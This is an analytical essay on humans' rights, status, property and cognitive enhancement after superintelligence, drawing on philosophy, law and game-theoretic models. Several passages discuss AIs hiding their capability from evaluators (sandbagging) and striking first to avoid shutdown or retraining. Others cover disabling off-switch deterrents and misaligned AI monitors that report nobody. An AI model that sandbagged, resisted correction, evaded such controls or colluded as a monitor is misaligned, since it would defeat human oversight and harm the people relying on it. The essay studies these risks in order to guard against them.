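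Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied that a being doesn't need a human essence to deserve rights. He argued that we would surely not deny moral status to a visitor from outer space who had consciousness and moral agency. If "essence" means the capacity for moral agency, he wrote, better memory or a longer life wouldn't take it away. He added that liberal democracies make people equal under the law without claiming that they have equal abilities, and could extend the same legal equality to people with enhanced abilities.

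The reply protects both unenhanced and enhanced people, since both are moral agents. Enhanced people might need that protection too. According to *Weak transhumanism*, J. Gray argued in 2020 that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status. But Fukuyama's argument is also about what people believe. People might find it harder to believe in equality once differences in ability became enormous, and Bostrom's argument that they should still believe in it isn't evidence that they would.

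### Competence and the right to run one's own life

Equality under the law already has exceptions. Courts can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't manage money or medical care, and no country lets small children vote. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether enhanced people could justly restrict everyone else's rights in the same way.

*Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the main part of Wikler's argument. Wikler argued that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but not in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. The majority then restricts their rights to protect them from the dangers it has created. If enhanced people rearranged society to suit themselves, adults of ordinary intelligence could become incompetent too. Wikler asked whether the enhanced would then be entitled to take away other people's rights,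 presumably with humane intentions, and answered, "In a word: yes."

The argument must show that a person lacks absolute competence, meaning the ability to do what a decision requires. Low relative competence, meaning that the person compares poorly with others, isn't enough. For example, a lawyer may understand a mortgage much better than the borrower does, but can't sign it for her against her will.

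English law uses an absolute test of mental capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses a term now considered offensive, also questions the tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom while still providing the protection they need.

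Wikler's argument could still succeed under an absolute test, because decisions may become harder. Choosing a pension might mean comparing three funds today, but judging contracts whose terms change every second in an economy run by superintelligence. A woman who can make the choice today could then fail the test even though her abilities hadn't changed. Current English law would leave her free to choose because she has no impairment, but a future legislature could drop the impairment requirement.

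She could keep her right to choose if the provider continued to offer three simple funds, or if a trustworthy AI explained the contracts to her. Wikler is right that people don't have a right to veto every social arrangement that disadvantages them. But that doesn't entitle the enhanced to choose an arrangement that makes others incompetent when a slightly less convenient one would let those people keep their rights. The enhanced also have a special duty to reduce the dangers they create for others.

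*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) uses classical liberalism to answer Wikler. It argues that competent people may restrict incompetent people's liberties for their own good, but that enhanced people may not do this to people of normal ability. This reply is most convincing if the standard of competence stays the same. If ordinary adults could no longer understand the choices they faced, its defenders would also have to show that enhanced people had a duty to keep those choices understandable.

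*Epistocratic Paternalism* considers the same problem in personal life and in government. It argues that taking charge of someone's decisions is plausibly justified when that person's competence is low enough and whoever takes charge would do enough better, but that knowing better is not enough on its own. Estlund similarly argues that even a right based on a person's sovereignty over her own life has limits that depend on her competence.

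A benevolent superintelligence could meet the second condition by a huge margin. If a large enough improvement can justify taking over a competent person's decisions, no adult would be safe from being overruled for their own good. If low competence is always required, anyone able to run their own life is also entitled to run it badly. The rule that an unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity fits better with always requiring low competence.

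Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how exclusion could extend to politics. Adults run democracies that exclude children and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Much more capable beings might claim a similar right to create institutions too complex for ordinary adults. But children usually gain the vote when they grow up, while unenhanced people might never gain it. Disability law has also moved toward inclusion. In 2006 the British Parliament abolished the common-law rule that barred some people from voting because of their mental state.

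Wikler imagined that most citizens would be enhanced. If superintelligence comes first, no group of humans will have that advantage. The owners of AIs may have better advice, but that doesn't make them more competent themselves, and others could make equally good decisions with the same help. An AI that governed directly could apply Wikler's argument to all humans. Hanson asks people who think their superior minds justify ruling others' lives whether they would let future people with greatly enhanced minds rule theirs.

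### Humanity without justice

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we would have to treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that they could have no property.

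Hume held that rules of justice, such as those about property, arise because they are useful to people who live together. If one side can take whatever it wants and the other can't fight back, the stronger side gains little by accepting such rules. In the bargaining model, humans would be in the position of the powerless creatures Hume imagined once AI no longer depended on them at all and they could no longer damage it.

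People might receive as much out of kindness as they would as a matter of justice, but they couldn't claim it as their due. If the bookkeeper has a right to her dividend, anyone who stops it wrongs her and owes her the money, whereas if it is a kindness, she can only ask for it to continue.

Many philosophers reject the view that justice depends on mutual advantage. Buchanan argued in 1990 that people can have rights because of what they are like, regardless of what they can contribute. Someone with a severe lifelong disability and no family may be unable to contribute or retaliate, yet stealing from him is unjust as well as unkind. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. If justice depended on the power to resist, Europeans' better weapons would have made their seizure of land less unjust,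 which is hard to believe.

Hume's account is more convincing as a prediction of how the strong behave than as a theory of what they owe the weak. The objections to it give superintelligent beings a reason to respect people's rights, but that reason would motivate only those that cared about acting justly.

### Esteem when machines do better

Machines have surpassed people at some prestigious activities for decades, so there is already evidence about social status. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now run a program that beats any grandmaster. People still follow the world championship, and Magnus Carlsen became a celebrity when no human had a realistic chance against the best programs. Tournaments treat secret computer help as cheating, which suggests that players and spectators value what a human can do unaided.

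The history of Go is less reassuring. Lee Sedol, one of the game's greatest players, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat. He was still famous and admired, but being the best human no longer meant as much to him.

Esteem that comes from being useful is more vulnerable to competition from machines than esteem for human achievement. Board games are a special case because spectators want to watch people compete, even if machines play better. Patients want the right diagnosis, so they may have no use for a doctor who is less accurate than a machine.

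*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people generally preferred to see workers replaced by other humans rather than by robots, but that this preference reversed when they considered losing their own jobs. Replacement by a robot felt less threatening to their sense of self than replacement by a person, though more threatening to their economic future.

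Studies suggest that the effect of unemployment on well-being also depends on how many others are out of work. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found in British survey data that unemployed people reported better well-being when more of those around them were unemployed too. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired. They still had no job, but retired people aren't expected to have one. These studies measured well-being rather than esteem, but they suggest that the stigma of not working might fade if hardly anyone worked.

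People could still lose self-respect even if nobody looked down on them. A speculative essay in Big Think raises the worry that, once phones are smarter than their owners, people will come to trust the voice in their earbuds more than their own thoughts, and will feel smaller and less consequential.

AI that surpasses everyone can leave people's ranks among themselves unchanged, but enhancing only some people changes those ranks. The table shows the percentage of people whom each of three unenhanced people would outrank if enhancement lifted a randomly chosen part of the population above everyone else in ability.

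| Share of people enhanced | Previously outranked 99% | Previously outranked 50% | Previously outranked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Once most people were enhanced, even the most talented unenhanced people would rank near the bottom, as in Wikler's example of the city. They would lose far more rank than people who were already near the bottom. The enhanced could lose rank too if each new group outcompeted the last, which *Enhancement and obsolescence* calls an "enhanced rat race".

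AI can also divide people without enhancing anyone. In a 2026 essay, the economist Glenn Loury writes that AI could let people of average ability compete with cleverer ones, much as eyeglasses made poor eyesight irrelevant to most jobs. Or it could multiply the output of people who are already highly capable, so that small differences in ability produce large differences in income. He expects the second effect to dominate, at least in the near to medium term. A superintelligence that needed no human direction would remove the reward for directing it well, but differences between those who owned AI and those who didn't could remain.

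*Moral enhancement and those left behind* argues that widespread moral enhancement would raise the standards for praise and blame, making it much harder for unenhanced people to do anything praiseworthy or avoid blame. A man who loses his temper twice a year seems patient today, but might seem badly behaved among neighbours who never lose theirs. He probably faces less pressure from comparison with a chatbot that never gets angry, because people don't usually expect one another to be as patient as a machine.

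## Property, law and agreements made in advance

A retired couple with a paid-off house and some shares don't need an employer. They can't strike, and no company depends on their business, but the law entitles them to the same dividend per share as any other owner and lets them keep strangers out of their house. If the law gave everyone this security after superintelligence arrived, people could live well without bargaining power.

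### Retiring among machines

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that good law matters more than giving AIs the right values. He compared living with AIs to choosing a foreign country to live in. A worker would want a country that valued her skills, while a retiree would care mostly about prices and whether the neighbours respected her property. Neither would choose based on surveys of the inhabitants' moral opinions. Humans would be like the worker until AIs became vastly more capable, and like the retiree afterwards. Hanson expected that if AIs kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on income from their property in a much richer world, though they would not be central to it.

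Sharing property law with AIs could protect humans because AIs would have their own reasons to uphold it. An AI that could lose its power station to any stronger AI would have to spend money on defence that it might otherwise invest. If a court let one AI seize a human pensioner's shares, every AI that expected to be the weaker party one day would have reason to worry about its own property.

But a legal system can protect some owners well and others badly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) recounts how the Inquisition in Portugal concentrated on the richest Jewish merchants and took everything its victims owned. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade there. The seizures continued even though the merchants were useful to the country. People who lived on investments after superintelligence might not be useful, and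 AIs could rob them without setting a precedent that threatened AIs, since no AI risks becoming a human. Hanson's argument also requires several AIs of comparable strength, because a single dominant AI would have no peers to keep the peace with.

### Property rights for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Their aim is human safety, and the proposal doesn't depend on AIs being conscious. Under current law an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, it can expect the company to shut it down or retrain it, so it has a reason to strike first. The company can foresee this and has a reason to act even sooner. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything. Granting it only a right not to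 be shut down wouldn't help much either, because whatever the AI gained humans would lose, and the AI would doubt that humans would keep honouring the right.

Trade gives humans and AIs a reason not to attack each other. Humans might offer an AI computing time in return for a cancer drug. In Salib and Goldstein's numerical illustration, a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 10 points once, while each round of honest trade earns each side 4. Three rounds of trade are therefore worth more than the attack.

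An AI that owns property can also be fined, which makes it possible to impose legal duties on it. Governments could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. The fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or a general right to privacy.

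They don't expect any of this to work on an AI that could reliably overpower humanity and lose little in doing so. Such an AI "may simply not need anything from humans", and if it comes first, they write, "We are dead either way."

Their own example of a war shows why. Suppose a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting and humans about 1%. Any settlement both preferred to war would then leave humans with less than 2%.

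Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach this point. They argue that even a superintelligence might not, because comparative advantage could keep human work useful. An AI short of energy might also build fusion reactors and then no longer compete with people for it. But as with Noah Smith's version of the argument, people's work could remain useful without earning them enough to live on.

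Their model also requires trade to have no known end date. If an AI could predict when human labour would stop being worth buying, it would have no reason to keep its promises in the last round, and both sides would have less reason to trust each other in earlier rounds. The case for early rights also assumes that conflict is nearly certain without them. Anyone who thinks humans could control AIs for a long time without giving them property will worry more that an AI might use its wealth to become unbeatable, a danger Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

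### Who could live on capital

Even perfectly enforced property law protects people only in proportion to what they own. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of the world's population owns about 2% of its wealth, and the richest tenth owns about three-quarters. Someone with no savings would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

People who do own capital can become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose a woman has $1 million in shares and all capital earns 20% a year after inflation. She spends half of her return and reinvests the rest, so her wealth grows by 10% a year. AIs and the companies they run reinvest everything, and total capital grows by almost exactly 20%. She also pays $5,000 a year to rent the land under her house, and land rents rise as fast as total capital.

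| Year | Her yearly income | Her share of all capital, compared with the start | Land rent as a fraction of her spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | $519,000 | 42% | 12% |
| 20 | $1.35 million | 18% | 28% |
| 30 | $3.49 million | 7% | 68% |

After 30 years she spends 17 times as much as she did at the start, but more than two-thirds of it goes on renting land. By year 35 the rent exceeds her whole budget. She could avoid this by buying the land early or reinvesting more. A billionaire who earned the same return and also spent $100,000 a year would still have over 99% of his original share after 30 years. Small owners fall behind because they have to live on their returns. If AIs could own property, many would probably save like the billionaire.

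The ranking among humans might also become permanent. Today people with little money can overtake people with a lot of it, partly because talent is hard to buy. An investor has to recognise gifted people and persuade them to work for him. The Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane with the profits of a bicycle business and succeeded, while Samuel Langley's failed despite money from the US War Department. With superintelligence, anyone who could pay for the computing could run as many copies of the best engineer as they liked. People who had no capital when human work lost its value would have almost no way to catch up with those who did, and the children of both groups would inherit their positions.

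Governments could redistribute the capital, but the historian Walter Scheidel found that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Inequality between countries could also become permanent, because a national dividend might not reach foreigners and a rich country that no longer needed workers would have less reason to admit immigrants.

Such a ruling class might not be secure either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives an example in which 5% of people control something AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. This elite stays above the pre-AI baseline, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until the AI can keep 92% of its productivity without human cooperation. When the AI can keep only half, everyone else already needs it to have an alignment of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, to stay above that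 baseline. The difference comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

### Owners who cannot check their claims

The AI researcher Beren Millidge and others object that owners will lose property if they can't understand or enforce their claims to it. For example, a man might own 1% of a company that AIs run. The AIs could sell its best patent cheaply to another firm, then issue nine new shares for every existing one and give them all to a third firm, cutting his stake to 0.1%. They could justify each step in a thousand pages of analysis. A court could undo both deals only if the judge could tell that they were unfair.

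People can sometimes keep property they don't understand. A five-year-old heiress may not know what a bond is, but a trustee who steals her bonds has to answer to a judge who does. This works because the judge is about as capable as the trustee and gains nothing from the theft. A human judge would be less capable than a superintelligent trustee. An AI judge could be as capable, but the heiress couldn't tell whose side it was on.

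Millidge's objection applies most strongly to shares and other complicated claims. A family notices when somebody takes its house, but can get it back only if somebody with enough power is willing to help.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to settle terms while they still have it. But a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep those terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

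In 1868, after a war that had gone badly for its army, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and their allies. An expedition found gold there in 1874, and the government took the hills within three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, but the tribes have refused the money and still don't have the land.

Mohseni models the problem in two periods. In the first, humans and an AI make a bargain while humans can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI. If humans halt it, that bargain stays in force. Otherwise the two sides bargain again in the second period, when the AI is stronger.

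In one worked case, the AI has an alignment of 0.8, and the first bargain gives humans all the resources. Their payoff is 0.95, compared with a pre-AI baseline of 0.63. The later AI would be 50 times as capable and would make resources so much more productive that humans would get the same 0.95 from a 30% share. A 40% share would give them 0.98, and the AI's share would rise from zero to 60%, so both sides would prefer this split to a halt. But if the later AI didn't need humans and had all the bargaining weight, humans could end up with only 0.13. Humans therefore halt the transition, and both sides lose these potential gains.

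If the AI could bind itself to the 40% share, humans would let the transition go ahead. An AI that cared enough wouldn't need to bind itself, but in this case its alignment would have to be at least 0.995. Moderate care can even make the problem worse, because it gives humans a better first bargain and so more to lose by going on. Mohseni varied the later AI's independence and bargaining weight, and found halts that left both sides worse off in 65% of the combinations when alignment was 0, 86% when it was 0.8, and none when it was at least 0.998.

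In the model, humans are a single party that can decide to halt. In practice, a company or country that stopped alone might only lose its place to a rival, and some people would expect to profit from continuing. Humans could therefore continue past the point where they should halt, even if they all understood the danger.

### AIs that conceal their capability

People also need to know when that point is near, and tests of AI capability might not tell them. Suppose that humans expect to lose, on average, from a highly capable AI, and will halt any AI they find to be one. In Mohseni's model, such an AI hides its capability if:

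cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V

V is what the AI gains if humans let it continue, and η is the chance that evaluators catch it hiding. If V is 10 and hiding lowers the AI's payoff by 2, the AI hides unless η is at least 80%.

An AI that cares about people also has an incentive to hide its capability, because it can't help them if they halt it. Catching an AI hiding its capability would therefore not show that it was hostile. Humans would still let AIs that appeared weak continue, as long as enough of them really were weak. For example, suppose a weak AI brings humans a benefit of 1, a highly capable one brings an average loss of 4, and evaluators catch half of those that hide. Humans would then do best to let the AIs that appeared weak continue unless more than a third of all AIs were highly capable.

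There is already evidence that AIs could hide what they can do to avoid a halt. Van der Weij and colleagues, whom Mohseni cites, showed that people can get language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, though that is different from a model choosing on its own to underperform for this purpose.

Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone. If evaluators could also measure alignment reliably, a capable AI that cared about people would gain by revealing both its capability and its alignment, because humans would want it to continue. Without such a measurement, people might keep believing they had years left to agree on terms.

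### Terms that people could set early

Mohseni advises people to build mechanisms that commit AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition. If they wait, they will have to bargain for the mechanisms too, and the AI will have more bargaining power by then.

Some agreements made in advance would bind AI companies. In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Companies might sign because they think such profits are unlikely, and courts could enforce the promise as a contract. But payment would fall due only once the company had become one of the richest organisations in history and could afford to fight the courts or lobby for a change in the law.

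Governments could instead put shares in AI companies into a public fund before the profits arrive. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, and the state's Supreme Court let the cut stand. This happened even though Alaskans could vote and their work was still needed.

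A fund for AI income could do better if the constitution also protected the payments, or if each person owned a share that they couldn't sell and the government couldn't cancel. It would still have the problem of the woman with $1 million, since a fund that paid out half of its returns would own a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. A claim to a fixed percentage of total output would avoid this. If everyone together were entitled to 5% of output, their income would grow as fast as the economy, and few people would have to know anything about investment, though somebody would still have to measure output honestly and collect the 5%.

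Early terms could reserve power as well as income. Some governments have kept a "golden share" in companies they privatised that lets them veto a takeover. A public body could hold one in each AI developer and use it to veto any attempt to cancel the public's income or retrain the AI to oppose it. The veto would be useful only while the body's members understood what they were approving.

Salib and Goldstein suggest physical deterrents that wouldn't need a court. A global off switch would make attacking humans riskier even if it worked only some of the time. People could also build a system that would automatically cripple advanced AI chip production after an attack. This would hurt AIs more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. But AIs could keep using the chips they already had, and one with a large enough stock might accept the loss. It would also have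 a reason to disable the system first or persuade people to dismantle it. As in the bargaining model, the threatened damage would have to grow with what AI could produce.

Salib and Goldstein would also grant AIs their rights before AIs become dangerous. This would show good faith because humans would be giving up value they could have taken. It might convince AIs that humans intend to cooperate, which matters if each side would attack only out of fear of the other. But it wouldn't make an AI's own promises more reliable once the AI had nothing left to fear.

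### Who would enforce the terms later

All of these terms except the physical deterrents need somebody to enforce them after people have lost their leverage. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. Another AI would keep people safe only if it cared about them, and a constraint that makes the AI keep its agreements is a form of alignment. Laws and contracts could therefore specify what people should receive, but developers would still have to align whatever enforced them. This might be somewhat easier if the enforcer only had to uphold a few clear rules rather than understand everything people value.

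Several AIs could monitor one another, so that people wouldn't have to rely on a single enforcer. Suppose that aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones keep everything. If AIs that keep more resources multiply faster, the misaligned ones will take over unless they lose at least 20% of their resources to penalties on average. If the penalty is half of a misaligned AI's resources, monitoring must catch at least 40% of misaligned AIs.

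Now suppose that the monitors come from the same population of AIs and would catch 60% of cheats if every monitor were honest, but misaligned monitors report nobody. Once a third of the AIs are misaligned, the remaining monitors catch only 40% of cheats. If the number of cheats rises any further, it keeps rising until they have taken over. One well-aligned AI couldn't prevent this by being generous, because it would grow more slowly than the AIs that gave nothing.

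Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Humans would qualify, but a highly capable AI could probably deceive them more easily than it could deceive another AI.

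## Enhancement after superintelligence and whether people could catch up

Humans might need decades to develop strong cognitive enhancement, but a superintelligence could perhaps do it in a few years. People alive at the time could then become posthuman, although AIs would have a head start. But whoever controlled the technology would have to offer it, and it would have to work on adult brains and be safe, affordable and acceptable to the person.

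If these five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, a given person would have about a 33% chance of benefiting. They are probably linked, because a superintelligence that cared about people would work on safety and price as well as the science, while one that didn't care might never offer enhancement at all.

### Longer lives for people alive today

Medicine may be the largest benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when:

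(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also weights each year by its quality. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, life after a successful launch is as good as it is now, twice as good or ten times as good, but never worse. A person who lost influence and esteem might enjoy each year less. But even if each year were only half as good, the limit would still be 94%, because 1,400 years is so long.

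Access to the treatment matters more. Bostrom leaves the question of who benefits most outside the paper's scope, and he in effect calculates as if everyone gets the treatment. If a woman instead had a 10% chance of receiving it after a successful launch, and otherwise lived her remaining 40 years as before, the highest risk worth taking for her would be 77%. If her chance of treatment were 1%, it would be 25%. Bostrom writes in one version of the paper that it is "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, and in another that it is "plausible", which is the safer claim for someone who can't count on access.

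Waiting can also be worthwhile if it makes AI safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is 9.4 years when the initial risk is 50% and about 8 months when it is 20%. People who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

Rejuvenation would make waiting for enhancement much safer, though it wouldn't make anyone smarter. In Bostrom's model, a person has a 47% chance of surviving a 30-year wait at the present risk of death, and would have a 98% chance after rejuvenation.

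### Who would offer enhancement, and who would accept it

An AI that didn't care about people would supply enhancement only in return for something. People with property could pay for it as long as the law still protected their property. A company or government that controlled the AI might reserve enhancement for its allies, because enhancement would make an opponent more dangerous. It would have less reason to withhold a cancer cure, so people could receive excellent medicine for a long time without anyone offering them greater intelligence.

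People who die before enhancement arrives would depend on others' goodwill to be brought back. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers freezing their brains, or having a superintelligence reconstruct them from brain scans, videos and writings. He isn't sure that our successors will want to bring everyone back, or that money left in a bank account to pay for it would still be worth anything. He plans to write about uploading in the hope that they will reconstruct him, even if only to prove him wrong.

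Age could be an obstacle for people who are already alive. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that a brain has to learn to interpret the signals from a cochlear implant, which is why audiologists recommend implanting children who are born deaf as early as possible. Devices that improve thinking might also work best in young brains. A superintelligence might find a way around this, but it would have to test the method on people. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might predict side effects well enough to shorten the trials, but patients would have to trust predictions they couldn't check.

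Some people could be unable to afford the newest enhancements even after older ones became cheaper. Sparrow compares enhancements to consumer electronics, where last year's features get cheaper but the newest device costs about as much as ever. A government that wanted to keep every citizen's enhancements nearly up to date would have to pay to enhance the whole population again every few years.

Some people would also refuse enhancement. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. In the survey, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. The survey didn't cover uploading or whether respondents would step into the machine. Still, the results suggest that many people would reject an enhancement that required destroying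 their brain. Chalmers expects most doubters to change their minds once their friends and relatives have uploaded gradually and seem unchanged.

### Three ways to keep up

A modest biological enhancement would improve a brain without replacing it. Suppose it made a chemist as good at her work as the best AI. Her neurons still couldn't fire more than a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second, and her memory would still have to fit in her skull. The AI's owner could also start a million copies of it in an afternoon, but there would be only one of her. Even if she worked as fast as each copy, she would produce about a millionth of the chemistry, so total output would barely change if she stopped.

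Linking her brain closely to an AI would let the AI do the steps it does faster. The speed of the pair, compared with an unaided human, would be:

speed = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / k)

Suppose a person works with an AI that is k times as fast as a human, and her brain still does a fraction b of the original work. If k is 1,000 and b is 5%, the pair is about 20 times as fast as she was alone. If b is 1%, the pair is 91 times as fast. For the pair to reach even half the AI's speed, her brain could do no more than a thousandth of the work. Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

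The slower pair would be worth hiring if her brain contributed something that the AI lacked. In chess, that kind of contribution has shrunk. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that was also open to grandmasters with computers, partly because the amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since become so strong that even a grandmaster can rarely improve on their moves.

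Linking a person to an AI might enrich her experience and make her far more capable, but it would not restore the leverage that comes from being needed if AI alone could do everything the pair did. She has some information about her own wishes that the AI might lack, but this helps her only if the AI acts in her interest. The law might also require a human signature on certain contracts, which would give her some leverage while the law held, but an unenhanced person could sign just as well.

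Uploading removes the biological limits. An upload could run on the same chips as an AI, copy itself and add memory. But it would start with the design of a human brain, which might make poor use of those chips. Suppose that emulating the chemist's brain takes 10^18 operations a second, the highest estimate Restrepo cites for a brain, and an AI can do the same work with 10^16. A customer could then run a hundred AIs for the price of running her. She could redesign her mind to be more efficient, but if she succeeded, she would be selling the same service as every AI. Competition would push the price of that service down to the cost of the computing, and she would earn just enough to pay for her hardware.

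| | Improved biological brain | Brain linked to an AI | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Close to human | Limited by the steps the brain still does | Could match AI after a redesign |
| Copying | Impossible | Possible only for the AI part | Possible |
| Memory | Limited by the skull | Large, but the brain has to absorb what it retrieves | Expandable |
| Repeated upgrades | Difficult | Easy for the AI part, risky for the implant | Easy |

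Matching AI in ability would still help people understand contracts, notice fraud and negotiate without a representative whose loyalty they couldn't check. In Mohseni's bargaining model, this would reduce the AI's bargaining weight. That would improve people's terms most while AI still needed them, but AI might no longer need them by the time a superintelligence had developed enhancement.

Uploads might also gain leverage by becoming able to damage AI's infrastructure or defend their own. This is one reason a supplier might refuse to enhance them.

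### The enhanced rat race

AIs would continue to improve, so people would have to catch up repeatedly. Sparrow's "enhanced rat race" describes a similar problem among humans. He assumes that enhancements improve about as quickly as consumer electronics, so they seem clumsy after five years and are badly out of date after ten. A person who receives the best enhancement at 20 would outperform almost everyone for a short time. People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near their peak relative to others, but in the rat race they would spend only two or three, then fall further behind with each new cohort for the rest of their lives.

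Sparrow expects people with older enhancements to lose positions of power to younger people, envy them, and regret not having waited for a better version. An obsolete enhancement could even be worse than none. Someone with an implant that connects to the Internet might never learn to read, and would then be worse off than an unenhanced neighbour if the manufacturer went out of business and the implant stopped working.

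Each individual would still have a reason to accept enhancement, because refusing would mean falling behind sooner, but everyone might prefer a world where it wasn't available. Sparrow concludes that a society could be justified in banning enhancements that people can't update.

He accepts that obsolescence isn't a problem if people can simply upgrade. But parents can select an embryo only once, and surgery can leave scar tissue that rules out a better implant later. A drug may cause dependence that makes it unsafe to switch to a newer one. Superintelligence might solve some of these problems, and an upload would avoid them by replacing its software.

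Uploads would still have to pay for each upgrade. If the best available ability doubled every year, someone who upgraded every three years would have an eighth of the best available ability just before each upgrade. Uploads would also depend on the supplier, because a company or an AI that sold the upgrades could raise the price, add conditions or stop selling. Customers would have less bargaining power as they fell behind. Someone who receives a dividend depends on whoever pays it in much the same way.

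Sparrow's argument doesn't fully carry over to a world with superintelligence. He sets aside the possibility of runaway technological progress and assumes that people still compete for jobs and status, though he allows that competition might ease in a society so rich that nothing important was scarce. If AIs already did all the work and outperformed even enhanced people, a 30-year-old with an old enhancement would have no career to lose to a 20-year-old with a new one. People could still differ in rank, feel regret, and come into conflict over land or political office. His argument applies best to people with a single biological enhancement, especially one chosen before birth, and least to uploads who can afford every upgrade and can rely on their supplier.

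### Whether the same person would survive

The methods that would let people keep up with AI would also change them the most. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* that people who enhance themselves radically may end their lives without knowing it. If microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the conscious parts of a brain with chips would leave something that acts like the person but feels nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, the mind that remains after many changes may belong to somebody else. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with Horgan, she imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a package called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

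Chalmers thinks that gradual change answers much of this worry. He imagines replacing a man's neurons one at a time with circuits that behave identically. The man's consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade or stay as it was. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a single neuron could make the difference between full consciousness and none. He also doubts that consciousness would fade, because the man would go on insisting that nothing had changed while losing, say, all experience of colour. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because the circuits would make the man report that he was conscious whether or not he was.

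A similar argument applies to identity. If surgeons replaced 1% of the man's brain each month, it would be hard to say he died in any particular month. After 100 months his whole brain would be artificial, and it seems natural to say he had survived. A critic could object that survival comes in degrees and that he slowly ceased to exist. Chalmers replies that we would then have to ask whether the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us.

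Chalmers is less sure that a person would survive having their brain copied all at once than having it uploaded gradually. If a scan left the original brain intact, there would be two people, and most of us would say that the biological one was the original and kept his house and friends. It's hard to see why destroying the biological brain should turn the copy into him. Chalmers leans toward thinking that a person would survive such a procedure, but says he would hesitate to undergo it, though he would be happy to upload gradually. The dispute also affects legal status, because a court that decided the original had died might give his property to his heirs, leaving the upload with nothing.

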